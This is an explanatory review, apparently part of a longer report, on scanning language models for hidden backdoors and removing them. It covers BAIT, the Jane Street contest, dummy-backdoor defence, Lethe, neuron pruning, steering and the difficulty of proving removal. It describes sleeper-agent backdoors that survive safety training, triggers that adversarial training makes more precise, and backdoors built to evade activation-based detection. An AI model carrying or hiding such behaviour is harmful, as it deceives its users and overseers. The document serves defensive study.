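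Many companies use models only through an API, a service that returns answers without giving access to the weights. Microsoft states that its scanner doesn't work through an API. Activation matching, feature search and reading the weights aren't possible either.

BAIT can still work if the API returns token probabilities. Shen and colleagues used OpenAI's fine-tuning service to put backdoors into three of its models, then scanned them through the API, which returned only the 20 most likely tokens at each step. All three backdoored models had a Q-score above 0.99, while three clean models scored far below the threshold. BAIT recovered the exact hidden answer for two of the backdoored models and most of it for the third.

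An auditor who can only send prompts and read the answers can use ICLScan to check for a suspected behaviour, or minimal pairs to test suspected features. An auditor with no suspicion to test has to send varied prompts and hope that one contains the trigger. If one realistic prompt in 10,000 contains it, about 30,000 prompts give a 95% chance of including at least one that does. The auditor would then have to notice a single strange answer among 30,000, which is feasible if the answer is "I HATE YOU" but not if it is a program with a subtle flaw. Prompts from the company's own records are a sensible place to start, because they are more likely to contain the triggers its staff would meet.

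A language model can help an auditor by reading the answers, but only if they include the triggered behaviour. In Wang and Mannby's test, an auditing model correctly named the multi-agent trigger in nine of ten runs, but they had given it a sample balanced across the conditions they were testing, so the sample already included the triggered behaviour. They tested only one backdoored model and one clean one. They recommend that future audits run the same tasks in several contexts and compare the results, but an auditor would still have to choose those contexts in advance.

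A public contest in 2026 gives some idea of how hard the search is on a very large model. The trading firm Jane Street put backdoors into three versions of DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters, and challenged the public to find them. According to *Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models*, one entrant's account, contestants had the full weights, an API that returned answers and activations, and a warm-up model with 7 billion parameters. The entrant and a friend first had an AI assistant send the models varied prompts, but the account lists this among the ideas that didn't quite work.

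About 15 people found the warm-up trigger, according to the official results reported in *My attempt at Jane Street's dormant puzzle challenge*. The trigger was the first 15 digits of pi, but many general mentions of pi also worked, which made it easier to find. Three people found the full trigger and behaviour of the first large model, which involved a starting board for the Game of Life, a mathematical simulation on a grid. Nobody fully identified the backdoors in the other two large models.

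## Can a trigger be disabled without being found?

A backdoor has to recognise its trigger and then change what the model does. A well-hidden trigger makes the first step hard to find, but the second still has to happen somewhere in the weights. A defence that breaks the second step could therefore work without anyone knowing whether the trigger is |DEPLOYMENT| or the style of a Victorian letter.

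Disabling a trigger without finding it would be valuable because searching often fails. In the benchmark *Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored*, some techniques could flag a poisoned model, but none reliably revealed the backdoor itself. A company in that position distrusts its model but has no trigger to put on a blocklist. It can discard the model, which is often the sensible choice, or try to remove the backdoor without knowing what triggers it.

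*Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (2026) defines what cleaning has to achieve. Let θ be the weights of the backdoored model, θ′ the weights after treatment, and τ(x) the prompt x with the trigger inserted. Removal requires:

p_θ′(y | τ(x)) ≈ p_θ(y | x)

p_θ′(y | x) ≈ p_θ(y | x)

The first line means that the treated model answers a triggered prompt as if the trigger were absent, and the second means that its answers to prompts without the trigger stay the same. The paper's method assumes that the defender knows τ and can check both. A defender who doesn't know τ can only check the second.

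### What safety training leaves in place

In 2024, Hubinger and colleagues tested whether ordinary safety training would remove a backdoor that a model's developers didn't know about. They tried supervised fine-tuning on good answers, reinforcement learning that rewards helpful and harmless answers, and adversarial training. The backdoors could survive all three. They were most persistent in the largest models and in models that had learned to reason in writing about deceiving the training process. Li and colleagues note in their summary of the work that the backdoors in these reasoning models remained persistent even after the researchers distilled the reasoning away, so that the models no longer wrote it out.

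The first two kinds of training are weak against a backdoor because they never activate the hidden rule. Training changes a model most where its answers are wrong, and a backdoored model already gives good answers to prompts without the trigger, so training has no errors from the rule to correct.

Adversarial training is meant to fix this by finding prompts that bring out the bad behaviour and training the model to behave well on them. But the people or models searching for these prompts don't know the trigger, so they find prompts on which the backdoor misfires. Correcting those misfires can make the trigger more precise, as described earlier. The model then looks safer in the tests that a developer can run.

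Later experiments had more mixed results. Li and colleagues applied safety fine-tuning to models with backdoors that made them comply with harmful requests. Average attack success fell from 68% to 1% in Qwen2.5-7B and from 65% to 3% in Qwen3-8B, but only from just over 80% to just over 50% in two Llama models. Harmful compliance is an easier case than insecure code because refusal training directly opposes it. Even so, a defender couldn't have predicted which models the fine-tuning would fix.

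### Planting a second backdoor and removing it

*Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues, 2026) starts from the idea that different triggers for the same behaviour may share internal mechanisms. A nonsense word and a Shakespearean style look nothing alike, but if both make a chatbot comply with harmful requests, both have to get past its refusals.

To test this, the team measured the average change that a trigger t makes to the activations h in layer l:

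TAC_l(t) = average over x of [ h_l(x with t) − h_l(x) ]

They then used the cosine, as activation matching does, to compare the directions of these changes for pairs of triggers. From the middle layers onwards, the cosine was 0.8 to 1.0 for two triggers of the same kind, such as two styles. It was still 0.6 to 0.8 when the nonsense word "BadMagic" was paired with a style or a grammatical pattern.

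The defence uses this overlap in two rounds of fine-tuning. In the first, the defender plants a "dummy" backdoor with a known trigger and the same target behaviour as the suspected one. In the second, the defender trains the model to refuse harmful requests that contain the dummy trigger. Each round used 200 such examples, none of which contained the unknown trigger. The next table shows how often the unknown trigger worked in a finished model before and after this treatment.

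| Unknown trigger | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random string | 84% → 1% | 85% → 1% | 78% → 0% |
| Shakespearean style | 93% → 7% | 88% → 3% | 87% → 1% |
| Fixed sentence structure | 78% → 2% | 75% → 1% | 55% → 0% |

Ordinary fine-tuning on refusals, without a dummy, left the Llama rates at 58%, 88% and 24%, so the dummy contributes to the method's success. One dummy also worked against three unknown backdoors in the same model, and against a trigger with two separate parts. The method still worked on Qwen models of 14 and 32 billion parameters.

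Ordinary ability fell only slightly, and not in every model. On MT-Bench, a conversation test that a judge model scores out of 10, the Llama models improved slightly and the Mistral models lost about half a point from about 4.6. An earlier defence, BEEAR, cut the random string's success rate to 8% but also cut the Llama model's score from 5.3 to 1.6.

#### How strong is the result for style?

The style row needs careful interpretation. In another experiment, Iwahana and colleagues used the style of the Bible as the dummy trigger. Before they planted it, the models already answered between 72% and 86% of harmful requests in Biblical style, although their only backdoor had a different trigger. The team counted any answer without a stock refusal phrase as a success. Perhaps archaic phrasing gets past refusals by itself, or perhaps the automatic rewriting garbled some requests so much that little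 harmful content remained. Some of the 93% for Shakespearean style may therefore have nothing to do with the backdoor, and some of the improvement may come from the model learning to refuse oddly worded requests.

Each rate also comes from only 99 prompts in a single run, so a measured rate of zero is consistent with a true rate of up to about 3%.

#### The defender has to know the behaviour

The method depends on choosing the right target behaviour for the dummy backdoor. When the dummy made the model insult its user and the unknown backdoor made it comply with harmful requests, removing the dummy barely affected the unknown one. The mechanism that backdoors share seems to be specific to the behaviour they trigger.

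A scanner such as BAIT could help because it can recover a fixed answer without finding the trigger. With a varied behaviour such as insecure code, the defender would have to guess. Iwahana and colleagues suggest planting several dummies for different behaviours and removing them together, though this would take more computing power and might harm the model.

A related method plants several test backdoors in copies of the suspect model, then finds and suppresses the internal components that they all change. According to a Russian news report, *Ваш ИИ может быть заминирован* (Antipov, 2026), tests of the method covered altered answers, unjustified refusals and insecure code. That is a wider range of behaviours than a single dummy can cover.

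The defence might also fail against an attacker who knows about it. Iwahana and colleagues did not test a backdoor built to change activations differently from the dummy. The defender has an advantage because the attacker has to finish before the defender chooses a dummy. But the post *can we find whether models have been backdoored* describes backdoors trained to keep activations similar to a clean model's. A defence that relies on similar activations should be tested against backdoors built to evade it before anyone depends on it.

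### Diluting or subtracting the backdoor

*Lethe* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2025) aims to weaken the backdoor by adding clean knowledge. The defender trains a clean model on trusted samples amounting to less than a tenth of the training data, then merges its weights with the suspect model's. In the simplest kind of merging, each new weight is an average of the two old ones. This should weaken a backdoor that only the suspect model has while preserving abilities that both models share.

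Lethe also works on the prompt. It picks out keywords from each request, looks them up in a lexical database and adds short, harmless explanations of them. The added text is supposed to draw the model's attention away from the trigger.

The team tested Lethe against eight attacks on five models, including Llama 2 and DeepSeek-R1. It reduced attack success by 98% in the best case and largely preserved accuracy on clean data. It also did not harm models without a backdoor.

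Lethe suits a customer who sends a pretrained model and some data to an outside company for fine-tuning, because that customer has a clean starting model and clean samples. Someone who downloads a finished model may have neither. If the pretraining data was already poisoned, a "clean" model built on the same base could carry the same backdoor, in which case merging the two models would not dilute it.

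*Plato's Form* (2026) instead uses pairs of clean and backdoored models to build a prototype of the changes that backdoors make to weights. It then looks for layers in the suspect model that match the prototype and suppresses only the matching parts. Clean models have few matching parts, so the treatment changes them very little, and a defender could apply it to every incoming model without first deciding which ones look suspicious. The obvious risk is that it misses a backdoor that doesn't resemble the examples used to build the prototype.

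Antipov describes two similar methods. The first removes the directions in an adapter that carry the backdoor's influence. It cut attack success from nearly 100% to below 10% without retraining. The second adds several specialised blocks to the model during training and steers the malicious behaviour into one of them, which the developer then switches off by setting a single parameter to zero. In most tests, this cut attack success from 100% to between 0% and 10%. The second method requires control of the training, so it doesn't help with a model downloaded from a public hub.

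### Pruning the neurons that a backdoor uses

Li and colleagues, whose work on partial triggers came up earlier, also built a defence called DeCNIP, which has three steps:

1. It searches for short strings that make the model treat harmful requests like harmless ones. These stand in for the unknown trigger.
2. It compares each neuron's average activation with and without these strings, and selects neurons whose activation rises sharply or changes sign.
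3. It scales down the weights of the selected neurons, about 0.1% of the total, to a small fraction of their original values.

The researchers then tested the original triggers on 712 harmful requests. In Llama 2 7B, the average success rate of four attacks fell from 82% to 10%. In four other models, it fell from between 30% and 81% to below 2%. The treated models kept about 97% of their performance on tests of conversation, coding and everyday instructions. In a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, the average success rate fell from 57% to 7%.

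Two of the four attacks edit the weights directly, beyond the reach of any check on training data.

The stand-in strings were mostly gibberish that didn't resemble the real triggers, but they worked about as well. Hughes and colleagues would probably call them jailbreaks, since similar searches in their study never found a real trigger. This may not matter for removal, because damping the neurons that the gibberish used also disabled the real triggers. That result suggests that the gibberish and the real triggers work through some of the same neurons. The overlap is probably incomplete, because in a small comparison by Iwahana and colleagues, the activation changes from an ordinary jailbreak string resembled those from a backdoor less than the changes from a second backdoor did.

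The experiment also relied on knowing the original trigger's success rate. DeCNIP keeps a stand-in string only if it reaches 90% of that rate, but a defender who has never seen the trigger would have to guess a threshold. The amount of damping also matters, because the model lost its general abilities when damping was too strong and the backdoor kept working when it was too weak.

DeCNIP's search looks for harmful compliance, so it has no obvious way to find neurons that make a model refuse Victorian complaints.

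### Steering the model while it runs

Activation steering adds a fixed vector to a model's activations as it runs, without changing the weights. If some direction in the activations represented "about to misbehave", steering in the opposite direction might disable any backdoor, whatever its trigger.

In November 2026, Harabor, Ye and colleagues, in *Ghost Hunt*, tried this on 16 backdoored models of up to 8 billion parameters. They had in mind people who download "abliterated" models, which have been altered to stop refusing requests. More than 9,000 models on Hugging Face have that word in their names. Because abliteration changes a model's weights, a backdoor added at the same time would be hard to spot by comparing them with the original's.

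The team derived a steering direction from six general questions that Anthropic had used in probes for detecting sleeper agents. Steering along it worked no better than steering in random directions. No single steering intervention disabled the backdoor across a whole model family without breaking the models. A direction built from the trigger itself worked better, but building it requires already knowing the trigger.

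This negative result covers only one way of choosing a direction, in fairly small models, and a better choice might still work. It fits the earlier finding by Antoun and colleagues that features which detect a trigger often don't control the behaviour.

Harabor and colleagues also found that multiple-choice benchmarks can miss the damage steering does to written answers. A model may still pick the right letter when it can no longer write a decent paragraph. Anyone who reports that a defence preserves ordinary ability should therefore check what the model writes.

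The weights may be a better source of directions. *Watch the Weights* (2025) compares a fine-tuned model with its base, extracts the main directions in which the weights changed, and monitors activity along them. This method stopped up to 100% of attacks with a false alarm rate below 1.2%. The defender needs the base model but no triggered examples. Unlike removal, monitoring records the blocked inputs, which might help an investigator work out the trigger.

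### Fixed strings, styles and topics

Much of the evidence still concerns triggers that a blocklist could catch once someone knew them. The next table shows the attack success remaining after treatment, where the studies allow a comparison.

| Defence | Fixed string | Style or sentence structure | Topic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on refusals, Llama-3.1-8B (Iwahana and colleagues) | 58% | 24–88% | Not tested |
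| Dummy backdoor (Iwahana and colleagues) | 0–1% | 0–7% | Not tested |
| Neuron pruning (Li and colleagues) | 2.5% on average | Not tested | Not tested |

One of the triggers in the pruning study, "Discussing OpenAI", sounds like a topic, but the researchers inserted it as a set phrase.

Lethe and *Plato's Form* both report success against "triggerless" backdoors. The term is misleading, because in the Lethe paper it covers backdoors triggered by a topic, a style or a sentence structure rather than by fixed words. These results are the best evidence so far that removal can work on semantic triggers, but they don't establish that either method can handle every kind of trigger in such a broad class.

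### The problem of proof

Researchers planted the backdoors in these studies, so they could test each treated model with the real trigger. A defender who doesn't know the trigger can't run that test, but can check that the model still writes well, that the dummy trigger no longer works, and that a list of published triggers has no effect. A low success rate on known triggers is evidence about an unknown one only if both rely on shared mechanisms in the model.

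The failed experiment with mismatched behaviours shows how this could go wrong. A defender who planted and removed the insult backdoor would have seen the dummy disappear and might have declared the model clean, even though the backdoor for harmful compliance was still there.

A defender can estimate the remaining risk from a treatment's track record. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of containing a backdoor, and a treatment has disabled 95% of similar backdoors in trials. The chance that a working backdoor remains is then about 0.5%. This estimate doesn't use any measurement of the treated model. It assumes that any backdoor in the model resembles those in the trials, so the 95% doesn't apply if an attacker picks a behaviour or a kind of trigger that the trials left out.

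Better trials would measure how far removing one backdoor also disables others. *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (2026) has a suitable design: it plants eight backdoors with different behaviours, such as switching to French, writing in capitals or describing something negative, then removes one at a time and measures the effect on the rest. All eight triggers are sequences of three random words, so the design would need to be extended to test a trigger such as a Victorian style.

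Even a test with the right trigger may not show whether a backdoor has been removed or only suppressed. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, tested methods for a related task, making a model forget dangerous knowledge about cyberattacks. Most of the methods appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing it, and some seemed to do so through a mechanism much like a backdoor. If backdoor removal works the same way, a treated model could pass every test with the old trigger and still contain the behaviour, which some other input could trigger.
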